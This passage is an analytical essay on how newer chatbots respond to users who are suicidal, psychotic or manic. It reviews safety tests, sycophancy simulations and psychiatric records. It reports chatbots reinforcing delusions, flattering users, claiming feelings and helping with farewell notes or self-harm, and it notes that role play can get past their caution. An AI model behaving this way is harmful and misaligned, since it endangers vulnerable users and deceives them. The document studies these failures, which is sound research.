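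| Measure of poor replies | Cut | Change in their number with 1.5 times the exposure | Growth in exposure that cancels the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimate for real conversations | 65% | −47% | 2.9 times |
| Automated test, difficult conversations | 61% | −41% | 2.6 times |
| Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | 52% | −28% | 2.1 times |
| Forbidden content, self-harm intent | 47% | −20% | 1.9 times |

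The last three rows come from conversations that OpenAI chose because they were difficult, so they don't describe typical use. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. If only the number of users grows, the number of poor replies falls on every measure. If each user also sends 50 percent more messages, exposure rises to 2.25 times its earlier level. Poor replies then fall by 21 and 12 percent on the first two measures but rise by 8 and 20 percent on the other two. Total harm may therefore not have fallen, even though the model improved a lot.

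### Was it capability that reduced the failures?

For the update, OpenAI trained the same model further, targeting these conversations. The model's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, fell from 46 to 44 percent, and its rate of invented answers rose from 49 to 52 percent. But on a new test of conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, its pass rate rose from 27 to 93 percent.

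Part of that jump comes from how OpenAI built the test. It based the test on cases its existing models were handling badly, so those models were bound to score poorly. But the improvement is probably too large for this to explain all of it, and OpenAI also estimated a large reduction in such failures in real conversations.

A developer can therefore greatly reduce some failures within weeks without making the model more capable. This is encouraging, but it doesn't support the claim that progress in capability makes models safer. Capability may have helped indirectly, if more capable models are easier to train in this way, but we can't tell from two versions of one model. The figures also count against the assumption that failures grow along with the technology, because a company that looks for a particular failure can apparently remove much of it.

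### Harms that start at a threshold

The formula works best for harms that weak models already cause in small amounts. Other harms, as Carlini argued, appear only when models reach a certain level of capability. A model that is too weak to plan a cyberattack does no damage by agreeing to help with one, so the severity of that failure is zero. Severity becomes positive when a later model can plan the attack. The formula can't describe that change, because a growth rate from zero and the logarithm of zero are both undefined.

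One can repair the formula by calculating H separately for each kind of harm and adding the results, but the trend in the total is then a poor guide to future harm. Total harm could fall for years because chatbots give bad advice less often, then rise sharply when a new kind of harm becomes possible.

Harms from models that work well need a separate term, which grows with the share of tasks the model does properly. Greater reliability by itself may add little to this term. If failures fall from 10 to 5 percent of tasks, the harm from failures halves, but the number of tasks done properly rises by only about 6 percent. Here too, however, a small gain in capability can have a large effect if it crosses a threshold. For example, an employer may decide that at a 5 percent failure rate nobody needs to check the work, and dismiss the person who did.

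### Setting benefits against harms

More use also brings more benefit. If b is the average benefit of a conversation, the net effect is

N × u × (b − p × s).

As long as b is larger than p × s, additional use increases both total harm and net benefit. Reports of a growing number of victims and of a growing gain for society can then both be accurate.

Whether progress should raise or lower concern may also depend on who is assessing the harm. Someone deciding whether to confide in a chatbot cares about the risk in one conversation, p × s. A health service that has to treat the people harmed cares about total harm, H. On OpenAI's estimate, the risk of a poor reply to a user with suicidal thoughts fell by 65 percent. If the number of such conversations had quadrupled, the number of poor replies would have risen by 40 percent, even though each conversation carried less risk.

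The subtraction also assumes that benefits to some people can make up for harm to others. Economists often reason this way about roads and medicines. But saving office workers time on their emails does not compensate a family that has lost a child, and many people would limit such harm whatever the benefits.

### When news of progress should change someone's mind

Whether progress should change people's concern depends partly on what they expected beforehand. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, discusses people who become much more worried each time a better model appears. If they already expected the better model, their level of worry should have taken it into account, and only the unexpected part of the news gives them a reason to change it. The essay is about the danger that AI destroys humanity, but Carlsmith notes that the reasoning applies to any risk.

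Suppose someone gives a 30 percent chance that very strong language models will arrive within a few years. This person puts the chance of serious social harm at 20 percent if they arrive and at 5 percent if they don't. The overall chance of harm is then

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%.

Suppose two people each think there is a 30 percent chance that strong models will arrive. The first thinks strong models are the greater danger, and their estimate of the chance of harm rises to 20 percent when the models arrive. The second thinks weak models are the greater danger and puts the chance of harm at 5 percent with strong models and 10 percent without them. This person's estimate starts at 8.5 percent and falls to 5 percent when strong models arrive.

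In general, if q is the probability someone gave to the strong models, a the chance of harm with them and b′ the chance without them, their arrival changes the overall chance of harm by

(1 − q) × (a − b′).

The first bracket measures surprise, and the second measures how harm depends on capability. The second bracket alone determines whether concern rises or falls, because surprise affects only the size of the change.

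| Chance given to strong models | Harm with them / without them | Overall chance before the news | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% / 5% | 9.5% | 20% |
| 90% | 20% / 5% | 18.5% | 20% |
| 30% | 5% / 10% | 8.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 5% / 10% | 5.5% | 5% |

A person can reasonably expect to become more worried. The person in the second row has a 90 percent chance of becoming slightly more worried and a 10 percent chance of becoming much less worried, if the strong models do not appear. These changes cancel out on average. Carlsmith concludes from this that nobody should think it more than 50 percent likely that their estimate of a risk will later double, or more than 10 percent likely that it will grow tenfold. People who call a risk negligible but suspect that the next model will frighten them are already being inconsistent.

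Real people rarely have such tidy probabilities. In 2021 Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent, and soon more than doubled it. He leans towards thinking the first number was wrong, and he advises people in that position to admit the mistake rather than defend an old estimate. Besides learning that a new model exists, people can also see how it behaves with users and how institutions respond, which may change their view of how harmful strong models are.

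Scott Alexander argues in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024) that a single shocking event should usually change people's beliefs only slightly. In one of his examples, a person puts the chance of a pandemic from a laboratory leak at about 21 percent per decade. Learning for certain that Covid-19 began with a leak should raise this to only 27.5 percent, because the person already thought such leaks fairly likely. By the same reasoning, a headline about one more mathematical proof should barely change the views of someone who expected such proofs. Alexander allows for larger changes when an event seemed almost impossible beforehand or exposes a flaw in how someone understood the world. He adds that dramatic events help people act together even when nobody learns anything new from them. A lawmaker may therefore have good reason to propose a rule after a headline that changed nobody's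 estimate of the risk.

### How surprising has the progress been?

Recent AI progress was very surprising to most people. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

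Todd was more optimistic than most about the FrontierMath benchmark, predicting a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. Models reached 94 percent by September 2026. Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 models would complete software tasks that take a person three hours with 80 percent reliability, and models reached that level in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but AI did so in September 2026.

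In an earlier forecasting tournament, experts gave probabilities of 21 to 44 percent to the scores that models later reached on three benchmarks, and superforecasters gave 7 to 20 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. By the formula, superforecasters who gave strong models a 7 percent chance should change their estimate of harm by 93 percent of the difference between a and b′. Company leaders who expected nearly all of this progress have little reason to change theirs.

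So most people have reason to revise their level of concern, but the forecasts don't show in which direction. Two people who were equally surprised by the progress should revise in opposite directions if one thinks stronger models do more harm and the other thinks they do less. The dispute is therefore mostly about how harm depends on capability.

Todd's comparison also contains a little evidence on this. Forecasts about use at work missed by less than those about mathematics. Most people expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 percent. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and none has appeared. Capability is years ahead of expectations, but its largest economic effects are not. Anyone who expected mass unemployment to follow soon after gains in capability should now think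 that the link is weaker, or the adoption lag longer, than they thought.

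## How newer models respond to people in distress

More capable models could fail more or less often, so researchers have to measure the failure rate. They have done so most thoroughly for conversations with people who are suicidal, psychotic or manic. Their tests cover what the models write, and other kinds of study are needed to find out how the replies affect the people who read them.

Two large tests from 2026 appear to contradict each other. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, found that the newest models were much safer than those from a year or two earlier. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable link between a model's behaviour and its release date, its size, or whether it reasons before answering.

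### Simulated users in a crisis

Transluce tested 77 model versions that eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. It created 157 fictional users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them deliberately difficult cases. Software played these users in more than 50,000 conversations with the models, each about 20 messages long.

Automated judges then checked the conversations for 14 behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion or steering the user towards human help. More than thirty clinical experts helped define the list. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in a crisis, and the other half are more exploratory. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their own users' chats and shared anonymised patterns with Transluce, which used them to make the fictional users more lifelike.

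With this design, the same user, with the same symptoms and way of talking, can chat with a model from 2024 and one from 2026, which no study of real chats can offer.

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 percent of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for the older GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Transluce also found that recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and that they directed users to human support much more often.

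Many of the remaining problems arise when a model treats the user's situation as a task to complete. Recent models still write stories about suicide when the details suggest they are about the user, and some help with farewell notes to relatives. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, says in Axios' *Study* (2026) that models are not good at detecting distress behind such requests. She adds that during the research a friend showed her suicide fiction that Anthropic's Claude had been writing for them, so the problem also occurs outside simulations.

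Newer models often combine helpful and harmful behaviour in the same reply. A model may urge someone to seek support but still write the farewell note they asked for. This is an improvement on older models, which were more likely to write the note without expressing concern, but the reply would pass a test that only checked for a helpline number.

One weakness of the comparison is that Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, because their makers had removed them from the chatbot apps. The apps may have had additional safeguards at the time. For models still in the apps, Transluce found that the app was not generally safer than the developer interface, apart from displaying banners with sources of help. That makes it less likely that GPT-4o was much safer in the app than in the test.

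### Real conversations, replayed

Moore and colleagues started with the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, from using chatbots. The logs contained more than 390,000 messages, and GPT-4o wrote about 90% of the chatbot messages. The researchers then chose 589 excerpts, averaging about 19 messages each, that showed the kinds of chatbot behaviour they wanted to study.

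They then replayed each stretch to other models:

1. The new model receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, including the original chatbot's replies.
2. It writes its own reply to that message.
3. Another model, GPT-5.1, judges whether the reply shows a particular behaviour.
4. The researchers discard the reply and go on to the user's next message, again with the original chatbot's replies in place.

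The researchers looked for 16 behaviours in five groups. Four groups are bad: flattery, delusional replies, replies that treat the relationship as personal or romantic, and help with self-harm or violence. The fifth, discouraging harm, is good. Their method's judgments matched people's ratings of chatbot messages about 78 percent of the time.

OpenAI's models did not improve steadily:

| Model that wrote the replies | Delusional | Flattering |
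|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots in the real chats | 86% | 62% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32% | about 21% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | about 21% |

GPT-4 Turbo was clearly less likely to go along with a delusion than the later GPT-4o, and GPT-4.1, which came next, was no better than GPT-4o. With GPT-5.4, the rate of going along with delusions fell by two thirds. GPT-5.4 also discouraged self-harm or violence in 63 percent of the relevant replies, compared with 13 percent for GPT-4 Turbo, and almost never helped with either.

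The 86 percent in the table's first row makes every later model look better than it should. The researchers selected stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, and a second attempt at the same messages will usually be less extreme. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but when it answered the same messages again, its rate was 50 percent. GPT-5.4 should therefore be compared with 50 percent rather than 86. Some of the gap between those two figures may also come from features of the real app that the test lacked, such as memory of earlier conversations. If so, the test understates how often chatbots behave this way in practice.

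Larger models were not consistently safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave delusional replies 64 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 gave personal or romantic replies 27 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for its small Haiku 4.5. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model with roughly nine billion parameters, had one of the lowest rates of delusional replies, about 13 percent. But it discouraged harm in only 5 percent of the relevant replies, less often than the original chatbots did.

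Letting a model reason for longer made little difference. For GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort lowered the share of delusional replies by 2.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. More reasoning can help a model recognise a delusion, but it can also produce a justification for playing along. The larger Qwen3.5 model's reasoning, which the researchers could read, often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as fiction or role play. In one case, the model reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story the user's love had made it alive.

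### Why the two tests seem to disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from which models each group compared. Transluce's oldest models date from May 2024, the month OpenAI released GPT-4o. DelusionEval goes back to GPT-4 Turbo, so it also includes the decline from that model to GPT-4o. A trend that starts at GPT-4o, near the worst point in OpenAI's record, will look better than one that starts a model earlier.

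Moore and colleagues also set a demanding standard by testing whether newer, larger or more thoughtful models were better across all the groups of behaviour. These models did not meet it, but one company's latest models could still have improved greatly.

The percentages themselves are not comparable, because Transluce reports shares of conversations and DelusionEval reports shares of replies. Suppose a chatbot gives a delusional reply 16 percent of the time, as GPT-5.4 did, and each reply is independent of the others. The chance of at least one such reply in a conversation with ten is

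1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.83.

Bad replies tend to cluster, so the true figure would be lower. Still, counting by conversation would widen the gap between DelusionEval's results and Transluce's 2 to 36 percent. The replayed conversations must be a harder test.

They are harder partly because the new model takes over a conversation that has already gone wrong. By the time it replies, the chatbot in the transcript has agreed for pages that the user has made a cosmic discovery, and language models tend to continue a text the way it began. In Transluce's simulations, a good model can steer the conversation from the first message and may never reach that point. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their models might not reach it in ordinary use either. But some real users were in this position in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. Anyone who then reopened an old chat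 had the new model continue a conversation begun with the old one.

The 18 real users' chats grew out of their own circumstances over weeks or months, which software may struggle to imitate. But 18 people are very few, and all of them had been harmed, so their chats can't represent distressed users in general. The main comparisons between OpenAI's models and between model sizes still kept their direction when the researchers left out any one participant.

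Longer conversations also make bad replies more likely. The chat excerpts in DelusionEval's main test are about as long as Transluce's conversations, but Moore and colleagues also ran a version that included more of the earlier chat. With 350 extra messages, models failed to discourage self-harm in 41 percent of cases where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30 percent. When they separated the effect of length from the effect of the bad replies that accumulate in a long chat, each additional 100 messages still added about 4 percentage points to the rate of delusional replies and 6 to the rate of personal or romantic ones. A 20-message safety test is therefore a poor guide to how a chatbot will respond to someone who has been talking to it every night for a month.

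*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) also varied the amount of earlier conversation, using one long simulated chat. A longer history made some models worse, but safer models used what they had learned about the user to intervene. Short tests can therefore make a risky model look acceptable and a careful one look less helpful than it is. Futurism reports that the researchers rated GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 as high-risk. Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 came out a year and a half after GPT-4o and were far more capable.

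The two tests agree on several points. OpenAI's models became much less likely to reinforce delusions after GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 did badly in both tests. The newest OpenAI models hardly ever help with suicide or violence. Users can still get past a model's caution with fiction or role play. Both groups also found large differences between models of similar age, so a user's risk depends heavily on which company's product they use. In DelusionEval, Grok 4.20 without reasoning gave delusional replies 70 percent of the time, more than four times as often as GPT-5.4.

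### Recognising a crisis and knowing what to do

The failure rate combines different kinds of failure, which don't all rise and fall together. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared three OpenAI models after thousands of users who found GPT-4o warmer than its successors had protested at its withdrawal. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten user messages each, on subjects such as panic attacks, grief and attempts to start a romance with the chatbot. Each model went through each conversation five times, and an automated tool scored the resulting 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

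| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Empathy scores hardly differed between older and newer models, whatever the users felt. The newer models recognised a crisis more often, but were also more likely to give advice that should come from a doctor or therapist.

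Average scores don't show how badly a model did at its worst points in a conversation. In one conversation, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. Early on, as the teenager described this, GPT-4o's score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In another, a lonely retired person gradually comes to depend on the chatbot. By the eighth message, GPT-4o's score had dropped from 10 to 4, while GPT-5-mini's had barely changed. But with a user who had panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored about two points lower than GPT-4o on the safety of its advice.

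Whether GPT-5-mini is safer overall depends on how heavily one weighs missed crises against unsafe advice. Its score rose by 0.79 points for recognising crises and fell by 0.42 for the safety of its advice. If only these two scores count, it is safer unless unsafe advice matters nearly twice as much as a missed crisis. Keeman and Keeman gave more weight to crises, but their overall score still did not differ significantly between the models.

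The evidence for a decline in advice safety has several weaknesses. The scoring rules penalise a model for answering a question it could have passed to a professional, and some of those answers may have been sensible. Michael Keeman founded the company that owns the scoring tool, and nobody had checked the tool's scores against human experts. Two of the three models are small versions, so their size changed along with their generation. The gap in the 17-year-old's conversation is still large enough to take seriously, though it comes from five runs per model.

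Models that recognise distress also do not always act on it. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) describes DistressBench, a test by the company Scale AI. In 35 percent of its conversations, leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correctly identified a user's distress but did not refer the user to a suicide hotline or similar help. (The figure is a share of conversations, not of chatbots as the headline states.) The problem was worst in longer exchanges, where the models offered sympathy instead. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) also reports that models detect distress well but often do not refer users to help.

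This is consistent with Transluce's finding that referrals have become more common, since they can rise a lot and still be absent from a third of conversations. Leaving out a hotline number is also less serious than encouraging someone to die, so the remaining failures are probably both fewer and less severe.

### What OpenAI tests for itself

Most tests, including those above, concentrate on emergencies. In September 2026 OpenAI published a broader one, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), people also talk to chatbots about difficult relationships, everyday stress and worries about someone they care about, and existing evaluations had largely left these topics out. These conversations are far more common than emergencies, so a small fault in how a model handles them, such as always taking the user's side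 in a quarrel, could add up to a lot of harm even if no single reply would alarm a clinician.

OpenAI also regularly covers distress in its system cards, which describe a model's safety tests. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, includes mental health tests in which a simulated user tries to draw out a bad reply. Because the simulated user can adapt to the model's answers, the test is harder to pass by learning stock phrases. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, add MentalHealthBench. All three cards treat users under 18 separately, which is sensible given how badly GPT-4o handled the 17-year-old in Keeman and Keeman's test.

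OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists three areas in which the company tracks dangerous capabilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In these areas, a more capable model is more dangerous if its safeguards fail. Replies to distressed users are not on that list, and the GPT-6 cards place them under health, alongside tests of medical answers.

A developer that writes the test, trains the model and reports the score can raise that score by training each new model on cases similar to those the last one got wrong. A conscientious developer would also fix the problem this way, so a rising score is hard to interpret without outside tests. Transluce's test covers models released up to July 2026, and the newest OpenAI models in DelusionEval are from the GPT-5.4 family, so neither includes GPT-6.

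### Capability or deliberate training?

Further progress should make models even safer for people in distress if their responses have improved simply because they are more capable, but not necessarily if they have improved because developers trained them to respond better.

Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, devised a way to find out whether a safety test measures anything beyond general capability. They took the scores of dozens of models on ordinary benchmarks, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and put them on a common scale. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so a single number can summarise most of the differences between them:

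c = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

Each z is a model's score on one benchmark, measured in standard deviations from the average. The weights w come from principal component analysis, which makes c vary as much as possible from model to model. The researchers ranked the models by c and by their score on a safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation near +1 means that more capable models nearly always look safer, one near 0 means that safety and capability are unrelated, and a negative one means that more capable models look more dangerous.

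Scores on several popular safety tests, including one on truthfulness, closely followed capability. A developer could therefore raise these scores without doing any safety work and present the result as progress in safety. Resistance to tricks that get round a model's restrictions had little to do with capability, while knowledge useful for making weapons increased with it. The models tested are now long outdated, so those correlations may no longer hold, but tests of how models respond to people in distress raise the same question of whether a better score reflects safety work or only greater capability.

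DelusionEval's results for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 allow a very small version of the calculation. The models are listed in order of release, which is roughly their order of capability. If delusional replies had become rarer with each model, the rank correlation between capability and the frequency of those replies would be −1. It is about −0.3. This is weak evidence because it comes from only four models, and the correlation doesn't show that nearly all the improvement came between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4.

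Comparisons that change one thing at a time are more informative. The GPT-5.4 models differ in size and capability but probably had similar post-training. The smallest gave delusional replies 18 percent of the time, the middle one 11 percent and the largest 16 percent, a range of 7 percentage points with no consistent relation to size. Greater reasoning effort, which raises capability without changing the model, lowered the rate by less than 3 points.

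Changing post-training has much larger effects. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts for its October 2025 update, which removed most of the poor replies without making the model more capable.

Training can also make models' responses worse. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models of different sizes to sound warmer. The warm versions' error rates on medical advice, factual questions and conspiracy theories were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. The warm models still scored about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks. The researchers also trained some models to sound colder, and these did not become less reliable, so the added errors came from the warmth rather than from extra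 training in general.

That result plausibly explains the change from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, though it can't prove the cause. A company that rewards friendly replies because users prefer them may get a more capable model that is worse for someone with a delusion, and ordinary benchmarks would not reveal the problem.

Delusional replies fell by about 35 percentage points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. If the 7-point spread within the GPT-5.4 family is a fair guide to the most that capability does, capability explains roughly a fifth of the fall, and changes in training explain most of the rest. This estimate could be too low if even the smallest GPT-5.4 model is already more capable than it needs to be to avoid delusional replies. But the small Qwen3.5-9B did better than much larger models, which suggests that avoiding such replies doesn't take much capability.

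Capability may matter more for noticing that someone is in trouble when they haven't said so. Recognizing the retired person's growing dependence requires piecing together hints over many messages, and better models ought to be good at that. But even here GPT-5-mini, one of the smaller models of its generation, did better than GPT-4o, so developers don't seem to need their strongest model to notice these signs.

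The failure rate has therefore fallen substantially since GPT-4o, mainly because developers worked to reduce it. They had strong reasons to, since OpenAI and Google face lawsuits over users' suicides and Florida has sued OpenAI, according to Axios. Better models have recently been safer, as some people expect, but mostly not because they are more capable. A developer that stopped testing for these failures, or went back to rewarding whatever users like best, could release a more capable model that treats users worse, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

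## What chatbot use does to mental health

Developers have made their chatbots less likely to endorse a delusion, but counting bad replies doesn't measure how many users become ill, grow lonelier or get better. Researchers have to study the users to find that out, and most of their findings so far come from people who used GPT-4o or models no more capable than it.

### How a conversation can strengthen a false belief

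In early 2025, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) retell his case in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* and ask whether someone has to reason badly for this to happen. They simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user who reasons perfectly.

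The user wonders which of two claims is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation they are safe. Each round of the conversation then has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two opinions. The more strongly she believes it, the more likely she is to voice it.
2. The chatbot gathers two relevant facts, such as the day's news about vaccines.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes something up if necessary.
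4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

Each fact is only weak evidence. If vaccines are safe, 60 percent of facts point to safety and 40 percent to danger, and if they are dangerous it is the other way round. A fact that points to danger therefore multiplies her odds on danger by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. If she starts undecided, one such reply takes her from 50 to 60 percent, and three in a row take her to 77 percent. Twelve take her past 99 percent, because

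1.5¹² ≈ 130,

which means odds of 130 to 1. Chatbots also give her facts that point to safety, so what counts is the surplus of misleading replies. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral when she becomes 99 percent sure of the false claim.

An impartial chatbot rarely leads a user to a false belief, since most of the facts it gives her count against it. A sycophantic chatbot's replies depend on what she says, which in turn depends on its earlier replies. One misleading answer makes her more likely to voice the false belief, which the chatbot then confirms again.

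The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users ended up sure of the false claim.

More capable models invent fewer facts, so one might hope that progress would break this loop. To test the idea, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that reports only true facts but still picks the ones the user wants to hear. Spirals became rarer, but they still increased with sycophancy. One can see why by working out, from the simulation's settings, how often a reply supports the false belief:

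| User's confidence in the false belief | Impartial chatbot | Always sycophantic, true facts only | Always sycophantic, free to invent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 77% | 40% | 53% | 77% |
| 90% | 40% | 59% | 90% |

Above 50 percent, the conversation tends to push the user further into error. The truthful sycophant passes that point once the user is about 71 percent confident, and a surplus of three misleading replies is enough to make her that confident.

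With two facts to choose from, the truthful chatbot can find one that supports the false belief 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²). With ten facts, it could do so more than 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.6¹⁰). The researchers simulated only two facts, but a model with more knowledge has more to choose from. A very knowledgeable chatbot that flatters with true facts would mislead this user almost as badly as one that makes things up. Making the chatbot more accurate would help her much less than making it flatter her less often.

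Warning users helps too. Spirals became much rarer when the simulated user suspected sycophancy and tried to estimate how common it was. They still happened more often than with an impartial chatbot if between 10 and 50 percent of replies were sycophantic. Above that level, the flattery was obvious enough for her to discount it. She found sycophancy harder to detect when the chatbot selected true facts than when it made things up. Torres also came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but his delusion continued.

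No real person or chatbot took part in these simulations, and the imaginary user has no friend, doctor or newspaper to contradict her. The model shows that flattery is enough to start a spiral, but not how often this happens. It also covers only one kind of flattery. *Characterizing the spiral* points out that writers on delusions use "sycophancy" for several things, including elaborating on a belief and mirroring the user's emotions.

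### What happened in real conversations

Elaboration is common in real delusional spirals. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm, much the same collection that DelusionEval used. Software labelled every message for 28 kinds of behaviour by the user or the chatbot.

The chatbots often rephrased and extended a user's statement, then told the user that the idea was unique and had grand implications. They attributed such significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 percent of their messages. So the users' beliefs grew in content as well as confidence, unlike the simulated user's belief about vaccines, whose content is fixed. Nine of the 19 users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about travelling faster than light. When evidence against an idea came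 up, the chatbots sometimes explained it away.

Users also grew attached. Every participant treated the chatbot as a person, and chatbots claimed or implied feelings or consciousness in 21 percent of their messages. After a message expressing romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they otherwise did. Longer conversations give a belief more chances to grow. But someone already in love with a chatbot may keep talking whatever it replies, so the romantic messages may not have prolonged the conversations.

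Participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in response to 56 percent of these messages, and encouraged or assisted it in response to about 10 percent. One participant died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot. Participants expressed violent thoughts towards others in 82 messages, and the chatbots discouraged violence only about a sixth of the time. Moore and colleagues give two figures for how often the chatbots encouraged violence, 17 and 33 percent.

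Users talked to GPT-4o in 81 percent of the chats and to the more capable GPT-5 in 12 percent. GPT-5 also flattered users and went along with delusions, though the researchers had too little data to compare the two models.

### What psychiatric records show

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) looked for cases of AI psychosis in notes on 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations. The researchers searched the notes for words related to AI, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the notes that remained.

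This left 73 patients. According to the notes, chatbot use had made the psychosis worse in 28 of them. Another 17 had used AI harmlessly, for example to find recipes, and 28 had delusions about AI without any record of using a chatbot.

| | Chatbot use worsened psychosis (28) | Harmless use (17) | Delusions about AI only (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First psychotic episode | 61% | 18% | 29% |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 57% | 82% | 79% |
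| History of psychiatric medication | 89% | 94% | 86% |
| Median age | 27.5 | 29 | 36.5 |

Bergson and colleagues judged that chatbot use had set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3 of the 28 cases. In 18 cases, it had amplified existing symptoms. Although 17 of the 28 patients (61 percent) were in their first psychotic episode, at least 14 of those 17 must have had a history of psychiatric medication, since 25 of the 28 did. The 61 percent is therefore not proof that chatbots make healthy people psychotic. The researchers conclude that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable.

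That is plausible, but how clinicians write notes could also explain some of the difference. A remark about recipes probably comes from the long-term care of a patient the staff know well. When someone arrives with a first episode, staff ask what has been going on, and a chatbot is more likely to come up as a possible cause.

The 28 cases amount to 0.013 percent of the 215,712 patients, or about one in 7,700. The rate is low partly because the total includes people treated for conditions other than psychosis, and because clinicians miss cases when they don't ask about chatbots. The researchers write that their estimate "converges" with OpenAI's figure of 0.07 percent of weekly users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania. The comparison isn't convincing, because OpenAI counted signs of illness from any cause in a single week, while Vanderbilt's count covered more than three years and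 included only illness that a chatbot had worsened.

A Danish team found 38 patients whose notes suggested that a chatbot may have harmed their mental health. According to PsyPost, the team searched the records of the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services. The number of such notes rose over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, told Neuroscience News that greater awareness among staff probably explained part of the rise, but that he thought many more cases had gone undetected.

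Case reports give more detail about how someone became ill. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe a 26-year-old woman with a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit disorder, but no previous psychosis or mania, who became psychotic after long chatbot use. The chatbot may have triggered her psychosis, but one case can't show whether she would have become psychotic without it.

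Most of the Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis got worse had used ChatGPT or another chatbot while GPT-4o was available. Since newer OpenAI models go along with delusions much less often, they should amplify fewer of them. The records don't show which version each patient used, so they can't confirm this.

### Would these people have become ill anyway?

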